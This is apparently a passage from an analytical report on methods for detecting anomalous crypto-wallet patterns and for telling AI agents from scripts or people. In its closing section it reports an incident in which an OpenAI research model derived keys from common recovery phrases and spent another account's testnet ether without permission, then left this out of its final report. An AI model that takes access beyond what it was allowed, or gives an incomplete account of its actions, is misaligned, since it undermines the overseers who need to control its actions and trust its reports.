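| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.14 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

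The procedure flags five wallets. It includes the one in position 4 because a wallet further down is within its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the two wallets with p-values of at most 0.005.

The threshold falls as the pattern becomes more common. If 3,000 of the 491,587 payers really run cycles and have at least five matches each, the procedure would flag every wallet with three or more matches. That is about 3,100 wallets, of which 103 would be false alarms. If only 50 payers ran cycles, the procedure would require five matches. Because the 5% limit depends on the null model being right, the share of flagged wallets that are true cases has to be measured by testing the detector itself.

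The standard procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For ten wallets the divisor is 2.9, and only the first wallet in the example would pass. For 491,587 wallets the divisor is 13.7.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a looser cut-off in a study of the prediction market Polymarket. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times with the direction of its bets chosen at random, and labelled accounts with a p-value below 0.05 as skilled. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 54,477 of 1.72 million accounts got this label. A cut-off of 0.05 could flag as many as 86,000 accounts even if none had any skill, so the total is weak evidence of skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts labelled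 skilled on one set of events got the label again on a separate set.

### Using a measured refund rate

An analyst can sometimes use a measured rate of returns as the baseline instead of a formula. For example, Bitquery counted 168,413 captured payments and 70 refunds in August 2026 for the merchant escrow on Base, where a contract holds the buyer's money until the seller collects it. That is about 4 refunds per 10,000 payments.

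Suppose W is a shop and its 40 withdrawals from Q are payments for completed sales. At the escrow's rate, W would make 0.017 refunds on average, and the probability of two or more would be about 0.0001. W's 31 returns would be far more than expected from such a shop.

The refund rate may not apply to other contracts, or even to most merchants using this one. One payment processor with 26 merchants made 164,928 of the payments. Bitquery does not break down the refunds by processor. If all 70 came from the remaining 4,079 payments, their refund rate would be 1.7%, about 40 times the overall rate.

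The expected refund rate also depends on what is being sold. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes a draft protocol designed around purchases such as flights and hotel nights, and points out that cancellation is routine in many service businesses. A travel agent with four refunds per 10,000 bookings would be more surprising than one with several hundred. The escrow's count leaves out refunds that sellers make as separate transfers.

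Some contracts should return money to the buyer after nearly every payment. For usage-based payments on Solana, Coinbase takes a deposit, pays the seller for what the buyer used, and returns the rest. Under batch settlement, refunds are ordinary operations alongside deposits and withdrawals, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*. If we compared such a contract with the merchant escrow, we would flag its normal customers.

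The baseline also depends on what counts as a refund. The escrow recorded 109 voids, in which the buyer got the money back before the seller collected it. Adding these raises the rate to about 11 per 10,000. August's figures also cannot include refunds that merchants made in September for August sales. The best baseline for W would therefore come from Q itself, over the same period and with the same definition.

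### Testing for a change on a particular date

Sometimes the question is whether a pattern started, stopped or changed when something else happened. Ling and colleagues test this for the daily number of x402 settlements on Base. They take the 21 days before and after a date *c* and fit a straight line to each side:

*yₜ* = α + β(*t* − *c*) + τ*Dₜ* + γ(*t* − *c*)*Dₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the number of settlements on day *t*, and *Dₜ* is 0 before the date and 1 from then on. α and β describe the line before the date, and γ is the change in slope. τ is the estimated jump, the gap between the two lines on the date. Busy days tend to follow busy days, so the uncertainty calculation allows neighbouring days to be correlated.

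A volatile series also jumps on ordinary days, so Ling and colleagues repeated the estimate at 159 placebo dates, all at least 14 days from any event on their list. A real event should produce a jump that stands out from the placebo jumps. If no placebo jump is as large, the same formula as for shuffles gives a p-value of 1/160, or 0.006.

That figure is too optimistic because the windows for the placebo dates overlap. Consecutive dates share nearly all their data, and 280 days can fit only six separate 43-day windows. The 159 dates therefore provide much less information than 159 independent tests would.

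Ling and colleagues identify six large movements:

| Date | Change in daily settlements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | +1,460,132 | Launch of PING, a token that people created by making x402 payments |
| 13 November 2025 | +1,958,337 | Three wallets began paying themselves |
| 28 November 2025 | −1,791,905 | The same three wallets stopped |
| 8 December 2025 | +646,615 | Payments to lnpay and t54 increased |
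| 1 January 2026 | −683,998 | Coinbase began charging for its facilitator |
| 9 June 2026 | +395,309 | One wallet began paying another |

The placebo test is most convincing for dates that come from outside the data, such as the PING launch and the Coinbase fee. The start and end dates of the self-payments, by contrast, come from the payment log. If an analyst chooses a date because the series jumped that day, that date will look exceptional beside ordinary days. A fair test would repeat the whole search on data without the event and compare the largest jumps.

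A second version of the x402 protocol, announced on 11 December 2025, had no visible effect on the series, which shows that the method does not find a jump at every event.

The fall on 1 January 2026 is harder to interpret. Coinbase had announced on 1 December that, from January, it would charge a tenth of a cent for each transaction after the first 1,000 in a month. That was also the smallest payment the facilitator accepted, so the fee could equal the whole price of a purchase. At that rate, the 31.6 million payments from lnpay's wallets to its collecting address would cost about $31,600 in fees, but only $6,917 left lnpay's cluster. The fee could therefore plausibly have ended traffic whose main attraction was that it cost almost nothing.

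But large groups of wallets also shut down in January, and Ling and colleagues say they do not separate this from the fee, which may or may not have caused the shutdowns. Sellers also had a month's notice, so some could have left early. The date is New Year's Day, when other things change, and the placebo dates include no other New Year for comparison.

Two comparisons could help test whether the fee caused the fall. If it did, payments through Coinbase should have fallen more than payments through facilitators that stayed free, although sellers who switched would exaggerate the difference. Payments to sellers with fewer than 1,000 transactions a month should have changed little, because those sellers paid no fee.

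The same method works for a single wallet, using cycles per day instead of settlements. If W's cycles stopped on the day Q's owner updated the contract, the placebo test would show how unusual such a stop was for W. It would not rule out another cause on the same day.

### Dependence between payments and wallets

The formulas treat each payment as independent evidence, but payments often come in groups. Suppose a wallet makes its 40 withdrawals and 120 payments in ten busy hours spread over the month. Those hours contain 60 ten-minute periods, so the wallet makes an average of two payments per period. If one payment in ten still has a matching amount, the expected number of coincidences is 40 × 2 × 0.1 = 8, compared with 0.11 if the payments were spread evenly over the month. Counting each payment only once would lower this number somewhat, but an ordinary wallet like this could still easily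 reach the six matches that the Bonferroni correction requires.

The null model should therefore keep such groups together. For example, the analyst can shuffle whole days or sessions, which preserves bursts of activity. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested this approach in simulations of traders on Polymarket, where the outcomes of many bets are related. When they used a null model that kept related events in blocks, together with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, 0.4% to 0.6% of discoveries were false on average. When they ignored the dependence, 12.5% to 39.4% were false.

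Wallets can also depend on one another. If one program runs 337 wallets and the null model is wrong for that program, all 337 may appear on the list of suspects and look like independent findings. It is safer to test each cluster of wallets run by the same program once, or at least to count clusters when reporting the results.

### Choosing the rules after seeing the data

An analyst who adjusts the settings until a wallet looks suspicious will flag many wallets by chance. For example, widening the time window from ten minutes to an hour multiplies the expected number of coincidences by six, to 0.67, and raises the probability of three or more from 0.0002 to 0.03. If the threshold stayed at three, false alarms among the 491,587 payers would rise from 103 to about 14,900.

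An analyst who tries eight settings and reports the most striking result has had eight chances to find one by luck, so recalculating the threshold for the new window is not enough. The simplest rule, from Harris, is not to test a measure on data that helped to choose it. The analyst could choose W's window and tolerance from the first 15 days and then count matches in the other 15. If there is too little data to divide, the analyst can repeat the whole search on each shuffle, trying all eight settings and keeping the best result. The real result then has to beat shuffled results that were also the best of eight.

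Choosing which wallet to test is also a search. If the analyst noticed W because it stood out among 491,587 payers, the correction should cover all of them, even if the analyst formally tested only W. Fresh data solves this problem too, because a prediction that W will keep returning its withdrawals next month involves only one wallet and one rule, so it needs no correction for the other wallets.

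### Why rejecting chance does not reveal intent

A low p-value means the null model fits the data badly. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, such as a developer's test, a faulty program or wash trading, because all of them predict many returns. So Ling and colleagues make no claims about the intent of the operators they describe, and Bitquery labels any reading of intent from behaviour as inference.

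Nechepurenko makes the same point about the Polymarket accounts labelled as skilled. The test kept each account's choice of events, bet sizes and timing, and varied only the direction of the bets. A low p-value therefore means that an account chose the right side unusually often. An expert on basketball injuries, a trader exploiting price differences between markets and an insider with secret information could all get a low p-value.

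The test can also miss people who acted on secret information. Three accounts bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before the US operation that captured him in January 2026. The profit of one matches to the dollar the amount in a US indictment for insider trading. The test classified all three as lucky because it cannot establish skill from a single bet. For the same reason, a repetition test cannot detect a wallet that takes a large sum from a contract and returns it once.

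## Judging whether an AI agent, a script or a person controls the wallet

Behaviour repeated far too often to be chance may still come from a person, a script or an AI agent. Most earlier research has focused on the easier problem of separating people from software, which leaves scripts and agents in the same group.

### Separating people from bots

*Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) trained a machine-learning detector on the 270 accounts that sent transactions in two Ethereum blocks in September 2022. Two annotators labelled each account as human or bot, and a third decided the 31 cases in which they disagreed, giving 133 humans and 137 bots. The researchers calculated 83 features for each account from about two weeks of transactions.

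The study's best models classified 83% of accounts correctly, compared with 51% if every account had been labelled a bot. The sample was small, so the figure is uncertain, and the confidence interval for one of these models ran from 77% to 88%. The most influential features included how evenly an account's transactions were spread over the hours of the day, how many it sent, the highest gas price it paid, and its "sleepiness", which is the longest pause in each two-day period, averaged over all periods. Gas prices would not help with x402, because the relayer pays the network fee.

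The 83% measures agreement with the annotators, who did not know for certain who controlled the accounts. They worked partly from statistics and graphs of each account's activity. If they took activity at all hours as a sign of a bot, the model would have learned to do the same, whether or not they were right.

The detector cannot separate agents from scripts because its definition of a bot covers both. An account counts as a bot if software has compiled and sent at least one of its transactions without human oversight. The data also come from two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they include few, if any, agents built on language models. New labels alone would not solve the problem, since scripts and agents can both run around the clock.

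Later work has kept the broad definition. Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Solana Bots*, included a toolkit for AI agents among the 586 bot programs they collected. But they avoided guessing labels from behaviour by taking 200 bot addresses from the public leaderboards of two bot services. Over one month, the number of transactions made by each address from one of these services ranged from just five to 6.7 million, so a detector that looks for heavy activity would miss the least active addresses.

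*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared all three groups using information that a website can collect but a blockchain does not record, such as mouse movements and scrolling. Twelve people, six scripted programs and three AI agents shopped on a test site. Four classifiers each sorted 600 test visits. They recognised every human visit, and all 100 errors in their 2,400 decisions were between scripts and agents. The best classifier made no errors, but the same nine programs appeared in its training and test data, so it may have learned to recognise those programs and could do worse with new ones.

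A seller could also test its buyers directly. Xu and Li wrote questions about long passages of text, and eight language models answered 96.5% of them correctly, while two simple text-processing scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. Keeping such results would give a seller evidence about its buyers that transaction logs don't contain. But a program can use a model to pass the test and then make all its later purchases by a fixed rule.

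### TRM's estimate of the agent share

TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain data, has tried to estimate how much x402 spending comes from agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, starts with $52.7 million that known facilitators settled on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025, in 198.9 million transactions. Three screens then remove payments that do not look like commerce:

1. Remove payments from an address to itself.
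2. Remove bulk flows that come from only one or two payers.
3. Remove sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

This leaves $25.62 million, or 49% of the original value. The screens are crude. They would remove an agent's purchases from a new seller with nine customers, but as Hodge describes them, they would keep the payments that lnpay's 337 wallets sent to their collecting address, even though nearly all of that money went back to the wallets' funder.

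Hodge then applies two definitions of an agent to the remaining payers:

| Requirement | Permissive definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator submitted the payments | Required | Required |
| The average payment is below one dollar | Required | Required |
| The amounts vary | Required | Required |
| The pattern lasts for months | Not required | Required |
| The payer is in the ERC-8004 registry or has paid more than one seller | Not required | Required |
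| Share of the $25.62 million | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Value | About $1.92 million | About $154,000 |

The first requirement excludes nobody, because all the data came from facilitators. Hodge also reports that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The strict definition fits that range, with an average of about $9,600 a month since May 2025, whereas the permissive definition would give about $120,000.

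### Do agents vary their prices?

According to Hodge, far fewer payers count as agents when their payment amounts must vary. Hodge reasons that an agent explores different services, while a script repeatedly calls one service at the same price, but acknowledges that this requirement may miss single-purpose agents.

Identical payments are poor evidence of a script on x402, where prices are usually fixed and an agent that needs only one service may pay the same amount thousands of times. Varied amounts are not good evidence of an agent either. The Base wallet that paid 183,820 different prices could be a script using a service that charges by usage.

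Here is how four invented payers would fare, assuming that their sellers pass the screens and their average payment is below a dollar:

| Payer | Permissive definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that buys web searches at one cent each, for six months | Fails | Fails |
| An agent that buys from 12 sellers at different prices during one week of research | Passes | Fails |
| A script that checks three data services every hour, each with its own fixed price, for six months | Passes | Passes |
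| A script that uses one service with usage-based prices, for six months | Passes | Fails, unless someone has registered it |

The only payer certain to meet the strict definition is a script.

The true share of agents could therefore lie outside the range of 0.6% to 7.5%. Suppose everything that passes the permissive definition comes from agents, but agents do four-fifths of their spending at fixed prices. The 7.5% would then be only a fifth of their spending, and the true share would be 37.5%. But if most of the payers that pass are scripts, even 0.6% could be too high. To find out, TRM would need a sample of wallets whose controllers are known, to measure how often agents and scripts vary their prices.

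The percentages also refer to dollars. A thousand agents that each spend ten cents would barely affect them.

### Labelling wallets by rule

The public tracker x402watch gives every buyer one of eight labels and publishes its rules. This makes it possible to check exactly why a wallet received its label. The version of 30 April 2026 has these rules for four of the labels:

| Label | Main rule |
|---|---|
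| AI agent | At least three of: four or more categories of service; five or more sellers; amounts that vary (a coefficient of variation above 0.3); clusters of payments less than a second apart; several sessions over at least seven days |
| Developer | At least three of: more than ten payments a minute to one service for an hour; 90% or more of payments to one service; all activity within 14 days; a wallet less than 14 days old at its busiest; almost no activity afterwards |
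| Self-test | Any one of: an address that resembles those of the seller's other buyers, with payments to only one service; a similar address with a single tiny payment; payments within 48 hours for at least 60% of a new seller's services, when the seller had at most three buyers in its first week |
| Suspected wash | At least 80% of the wallet's payments go to a seller with ten or more buyers who made similar numbers of payments, and either 80% of those buyers typically paid the same amount or 70% started within the same half-hour |

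A separate rule for suspected wash covers single buyers: at least five payments to one service, in nearly identical amounts, in under three days.

The rule for AI agents has the same bias as TRM's definitions. An agent that buys from one service at a fixed price can show at most two of the five signs, so it can never get the label. A script that buys from five sellers in four categories at varied prices gets it easily. The rule also depends on service categories, which x402watch assigns with a language model. A second model agreed with 78.9% of those categories in a sample of 199, but this doesn't measure how accurate the wallet labels are.

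The order of the rules matters too. A wallet that buys from five sellers at varied prices, is busy for ten days and then stops could count as either an AI agent or a developer. x402watch counts AI agents' payments as real demand and excludes developers' payments. Its table lists the developer rule first, but according to its text, the code checks for AI agents first.

The clearest case of suspected wash is the seller aubr.ai, which had 60 buyers. The typical payment was the same for 97% of them, and 88% made their first payment between 12:30 and 13:00 on 28 April. The number of payments per buyer had a coefficient of variation of 0.23, below the limit of 0.5. x402watch labelled 59 of the 60 wallets as suspected wash and the other as the operator's own test wallet.

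These figures are strong evidence of coordination, mainly because about 53 wallets started within the same half-hour. The equal amounts add little, since any seller with a single price would receive equal payments. A workshop in which 60 people tried the same exercise could also have produced this pattern, and x402watch cites no outside evidence to rule that out. The label also does not distinguish 60 agents from one script with 60 keys.

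The rule is much less convincing for small sellers. Suppose 12 strangers each try a new service once, on different days, at its only price. They all pay the same amount and make the same number of payments, so the rule classifies the seller as a wash farm. This could happen often on x402, where most payers are active on only one day.

x402watch does try to limit the harm from mistakes. It displays the wash label only when its confidence is at least 0.7, and it publishes operators' objections beside its own verdicts. It can also override a label when it has outside evidence that a wallet is legitimate. In one case, a wallet made 33 payments to a seller called KR Crypto. The wallet could have been the operator's own test wallet or an independently hosted server, and x402watch concluded that only the operator could settle the question.

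### What a registry entry proves

An entry in an ERC-8004 registry connects a wallet to a declared agent. Xiong and colleagues explain that the payment wallet is at first the owner's own address. The owner can change it only with a signature that proves control of the new wallet, and the registry clears the wallet field if the entry changes hands. A stranger therefore cannot simply list someone else's wallet as an agent's. But entries are self-declared, so the owner of a script can register it as an agent too.

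The registered owner may not run the agent. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries when they were created and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Several agents can also share one payment wallet, and the log then does not show which agent a payment was for.

A wallet's absence from the registry is weak evidence that no agent controls it. Agents that find work through the Agent Commerce Protocol are paid at addresses recorded for each job. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between these addresses and the payment wallets in the registry, so a search of the registry would miss all of them.

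By 3 August 2026, the registries held 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains, according to Jin and colleagues. They looked up the wallets behind 746 entries that advertised services through MCP, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. They found 605 different wallets, 445 of which had sent at least one successful transaction since January. The other 160 may still have made x402 payments, which this count leaves out because relayers send them.

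Good reviews in the registry do not make an entry more reliable. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each of three blockchains cited neither a payment nor a task. Posting a review on Base typically cost about a quarter of a cent. The contract stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can easily get around this by using a new wallet. ERC-8004 also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but no registry for these was running on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026.

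### When the operator publishes the address

Some companies announce that an AI trades for them and publish its wallet address, but this does not show how they make their trades. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, selected ten investment projects from more than 1,900 crypto projects that describe themselves as using AI. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as lending, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

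Four of the projects had public addresses, so anyone could follow their transactions. Even for these, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software had made the transactions on its own or a person had signed them. One of the four, AIXBT, mainly gives investment advice, so its public address is not evidence that it trades.

Published source code does not show whether an AI agent controls a particular wallet. Anyone can read the code of ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents, and learn what it can do, but trading is an optional add-on and the settings of each running agent are private.

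Yu and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said that most of these agents were basic connections to other services and that few could carry out advanced trades. This is fairly credible, since the team had good reason to claim the opposite. But it is one team's impression, and agents have become much more capable since then, so it is a poor guide to how many trade unaided today.

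The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an AI system pay without asking a person each time, but does not make the system better at deciding what to do. People announcing "autonomous" wallets often confuse these two abilities. A script with a wallet can also pay without asking anyone.

Stronger evidence has to connect each decision to a transaction. Yu and colleagues suggest several ways for operators to provide it, including signed records of what the software did and logs that match each decision to a trade. Another is a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can certify which program it ran. This would be much harder to fake than a log that the operator wrote. It would still leave two gaps:

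- If a copy of the wallet's key exists outside the hardware, a person or another program can sign with it.
- A certified program may call an AI model without letting it decide anything. For example, a script could withdraw 50 USDC by a fixed rule and ask a model only to write a description of the transaction.

An analyst with access to such records should therefore check whether a different answer from the model would have changed the payment.

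### What an analyst can write

Wallet W, the invented wallet that withdraws 50 USDC from a contract and usually returns it four minutes later, shows how the wording should change with the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the log, with very regular delays | "W's returns appear to be automated." |
| W fits a published definition | "W meets TRM's strict definition of an agent", with the date of the definition |
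| An ERC-8004 entry names W | "W's owner has registered it as an agent's payment wallet." |
| The operator has made a statement | "The operator says that an AI model controls W." |
| The operator's logs match a model's decisions to transactions | "According to the operator's logs, an AI model chose these 31 returns." |
| Protected hardware certified the program, the key exists nowhere else, and the code lets the model decide | "An AI model chose these 31 returns." |

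Several pieces of weak evidence do not together justify the last wording. Even if W meets TRM's definition, has a registry entry and belongs to a company that advertises AI trading, a script could still be making every payment. The first wording is also the right one for most wallets in a large study, where the analyst has only the log.

The wording should also specify which period or transactions the evidence covers. An operator can replace an agent with a script, or take over by hand, without changing the wallet's address or leaving a record of the switch in the log.

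## Telling a deliberate pattern from a fault or a side effect

Even when an AI model certainly controls a wallet, a retry bug can make the wallet repeat a cycle that nobody intended. If the pattern is deliberate, the intention may be the operator's or the model's. A script written to fake activity carries out only its operator's intention, but a model that spends money without permission has made a choice its operator may not know about.

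### Rival explanations and what they predict

In 30 days, the invented wallet W returned 31 of its 40 withdrawals of 50 USDC from contract Q within ten minutes, and nothing in Q's design explains the returns. Six explanations remain:

| Explanation | What happens | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | An AI model decides to take the money and return it | Timing or amounts that vary with events, and a change when the operator switches models |
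| Operator's instruction | A person tells a script or an agent to run the cycle | Cycles that start and stop together in all the wallets with that instruction |
| Retry or accounting fault | Software fails to register a withdrawal, then repeats or reverses it | Withdrawals close together, failed transactions nearby, and a sudden end when someone fixes the fault |
| Testing | A developer checks that withdrawals and payments work | Small fixed amounts, often in a new wallet or around a software release |
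| Wash trading for rewards | Q's owner also controls W and wants Q to look busy, or to earn a bonus for activity | Many similar wallets, a shared funder, and an end when the bonus ends |
| Rescue bot | A bot takes money that an attacker could steal and gives it back to its owner | Large, irregular withdrawals from contracts with a known weakness |

These can overlap. An operator may tell an agent to run a test, for example, and the test may contain a bug.

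Some of the six explanations in the table fit W badly. A rescue bot would have no reason to take the same 50 USDC from the same contract for a month. Theft, which is not in the table, is also unlikely. W kept 53.75 USDC in total, counting late and partial returns, but it also made 79 other payments to Q of at least 1 USDC each, so Q ended the month with more money than it started with. Wash trading is possible, but 40 withdrawals in a month would do little to make Q look busy unless many other wallets were doing the same.

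W made one withdrawal a minute after another and never returned it, a detail that a fault could explain. A program might do this if it wrongly registered its first attempt as failed. Such faults do occur. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a working wallet agent that made 108 transactions on eight blockchains. One of the faults it lists is that the agent reports a failure when the transaction has gone through. If the agent then retried, the blockchain would record two successful withdrawals, and the analyst would see no failed transaction that pointed to a fault.

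W's delays of four and eight minutes are less helpful, because a program that checks its balance every four minutes and occasionally misses a check would produce them under several of the six explanations.

Testing can also produce long, strange repetitions. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a run meant to demonstrate that a system worked, in which an agent called charlie completed 168 on-chain cycles in a row. A program deducted a fixed charge from the agent's account each time, so an outsider would see a balance falling in a straight line for no obvious purpose.

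### A Bayesian comparison

Bayes' theorem combines how common each explanation is with how well it predicts the evidence. For an explanation *H* and evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the analyst looks at the cycles. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing such cycles if the explanation is true. P(*E*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the explanations. Dividing by it makes the results add up to 100%.

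To keep the example short, suppose there are only three explanations. "Script logic" covers any fixed routine, including tests, faults and ordinary instructions from the operator, but excludes wash trading. All the numbers are invented:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 1% | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 8% |
| Script logic | 79% | 0.05 | 0.0395 | 61% |
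| Wash trading | 20% | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 31% |

The cycles are ten times as likely under a model's choice as under script logic, but script logic is still far more probable because it was 79 times as common to begin with. The model's-choice explanation also gets its high likelihood partly from being defined narrowly, since "a model decided to take the money and return it" describes the very pattern it has to predict. Scripts do thousands of different things, so only a few of them will behave like W. An analyst can always get a high likelihood by inventing an explanation to fit the data, so they should give such an explanation a low prior.

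The result depends heavily on the priors. Here the likelihoods stay the same:

| Situation | Priors: model, script, wash | Results: model, script, wash |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hardly ever use contracts like Q | 0.1%, 79.9%, 20% | 1%, 66%, 33% |
| The original example | 1%, 79%, 20% | 8%, 61%, 31% |
| Q pays a bonus for activity | 1%, 39%, 60% | 6%, 23%, 71% |
| Agents often use contracts like Q | 10%, 70%, 20% | 48%, 33%, 19% |
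| The operator says that a model controls W | 30%, 50%, 20% | 77%, 13%, 10% |

A model's choice becomes more likely than not once its prior exceeds about 11%. No one has measured that prior. TRM Labs attributed 0.6% or 7.5% of the x402 spending it examined to agents, depending on the definition it used. Using these figures as priors would put the probability that a model chose the cycle at about 5% or 40%. But they are poor substitutes for the missing prior, because an agent can control a wallet without having chosen the cycle. The result also depends on the likelihoods. If only one script in a hundred behaved like W, instead of one in twenty, wash trading would become the most likely explanation, at 61%.

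Two mistakes can make the calculation look much more certain than it is. One is to treat W's 31 returns as 31 separate pieces of evidence. A script that returns the first withdrawal will return the rest, so the later returns add little. Counting the tenfold advantage of a model's choice once for each return would give a factor of 10³¹ and make the model's choice look certain. The other is to leave out an explanation. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, the listed explanations share the probability that belongs to the missing one.

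It is therefore best to publish a range of results, each with the priors used. If the leading explanation changes within a reasonable range of priors, as it does here, the log does not contain enough evidence to decide between the explanations.

### What the logs of known agents add

Internal logs can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The largest published set comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading event that ran on Base for 21 days from 26 February 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 tokens. Users could write instructions and set five sliders, such as how often to trade and how much to spend, but could not choose trades themselves.

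Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B. Each call to the model had to end in a decision to buy, sell or only observe. The 7.5 million calls led to about 300,000 on-chain actions, so about 96% of the calls left no action in the public log. The internal logs contained the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's reasoning, its decision and the result on the blockchain. The researchers could therefore trace many patterns to a cause:

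| Pattern | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents traded six times as often as others | The user's settings | Trades rose from 2.8% of calls at the lowest slider level to 16.8% at the highest |
| Agents refused to trade because of fees | The order of the prompt | Moving one sentence from the eighth paragraph to the first raised mentions of fees in the model's reasoning from 3% to 74% |
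| Agents set to trade most often traded less than those at the middle setting | Numbers in the prompt | The model treated rough guidance as fixed targets, and removing the numbers restored the right order |
| Agents sold because of rules that did not exist | The model, encouraged by rule-like wording | Changes to the prompt cut these from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell |
| Agents preferred tokens named after animals | The model | In a separate test, the preference remained when the researchers swapped the names but kept the market data |

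The last pattern comes closest to a preference of the model's own. The researchers found similar biases in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. The cause of the invented rules is harder to identify. The model invented them far less often after the prompt was reworded, so both the model and the prompt contributed.

Testing before the launch found two faults that caused repeated trading. In one, agents treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again, and earlier entries of the same kind in their memory reinforced the rhythm. In the other, the prompt allowed an agent to put "up to 33%" of its money into a token, and some agents took this as a target and adjusted their holdings towards it at every turn. On a blockchain, either fault could look like a scheduled script or a person's deliberate strategy.

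These findings are strongest where the researchers replayed the same situations with one thing changed, as they did with 3,000 recorded scenarios before the launch. The patterns from the live event were observed without a controlled comparison. The researchers also built the system they were assessing. The agents could not have behaved like W, because they had permission to trade but not to withdraw.

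In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the same group (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) later compared DX Terminal Pro with DXAP, a newer set of agents that mostly trade with simulated money at live prices. They conclude that settings and the way the software presents information affect behaviour more than written instructions do. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest trading setting traded in 3.95% of calls when their instructions pushed them to trade, compared with 1.51% otherwise, so the low setting still limited how often they traded. In DXAP, instructions often overrode the same setting. An analyst who knows both the settings and the instructions therefore still has to find out which takes priority in that software.

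Two findings from DXAP show how easily an outsider could mistake a side effect for a choice. The software showed agents the three tokens that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had a similar market position but was not shown. In the public record, this would look like a preference for certain tokens. Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later, so the user's current instructions would not have explained those positions.

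Agents in the live event also made the same trades at about the same time without communicating. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults in DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within one hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest of these, the median gap between the 438 sales was 9.5 seconds. Barton and colleagues do not identify a single cause, but think that a shared model, similar prompts and the same market information probably strengthened the effect. A rule that flags wallets for acting together could easily have wrongly attributed these trades to one owner with hundreds of accounts.

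### Two incidents with known causes

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent test funds from an account it had no permission to use. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose currency has no value. OpenAI had not provided a funded wallet to pay the network fees. The model wrote a script that derived accounts from recovery phrases developers commonly use, checked the balances of 362 addresses, and picked one with enough test ether.

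The public log could show that the account had paid for the contracts, but not that the payment was unauthorised, because anyone who knew the recovery phrase could have produced the valid signature. The log would not show the search either, because reading a balance writes nothing to the blockchain.

The model's recorded reasoning is much more informative. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the line "But using public known key/funds ethically?", which was followed by the argument that the funds were effectively abandoned and had no value. This is good evidence that the spending was a choice, because the model spent the funds after its reasoning had addressed the ethical objection.

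The evidence that the agent then hid what it had done is weaker. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that it did, but the OpenAI statement quoted there says only that the model's final report did not disclose the use of the account. The omission could have been concealment, or the model could have treated the detail as unimportant, and the published extracts do not show which. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, although it had the internal records all along.

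The second incident was a mistake. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a token, worth roughly $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its operator explains the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash). The agent had a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged for money online. Days before the transfer, the token's creator had given the agent 5% of the total supply.

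The operator traces the mistake through these steps:

1. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the agent's conversation impossible to load.
2. The operator started a new session, which erased the agent's working memory.
3. The agent read its old conversations and relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already held 52 million of them.
4. It bought about $300 worth for the stranger, checked its balance only afterwards, and took the whole balance to be the new purchase.
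5. It sent everything.

An outsider could have seen that this gift was far larger than the earlier ones and suspected an error. But the agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded the token, and the mistake attracted so much attention that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Someone who saw only the transactions could reasonably have suspected a publicity stunt. The operator's account is detailed and technically plausible, but the operator also has the most reason to deny a stunt.

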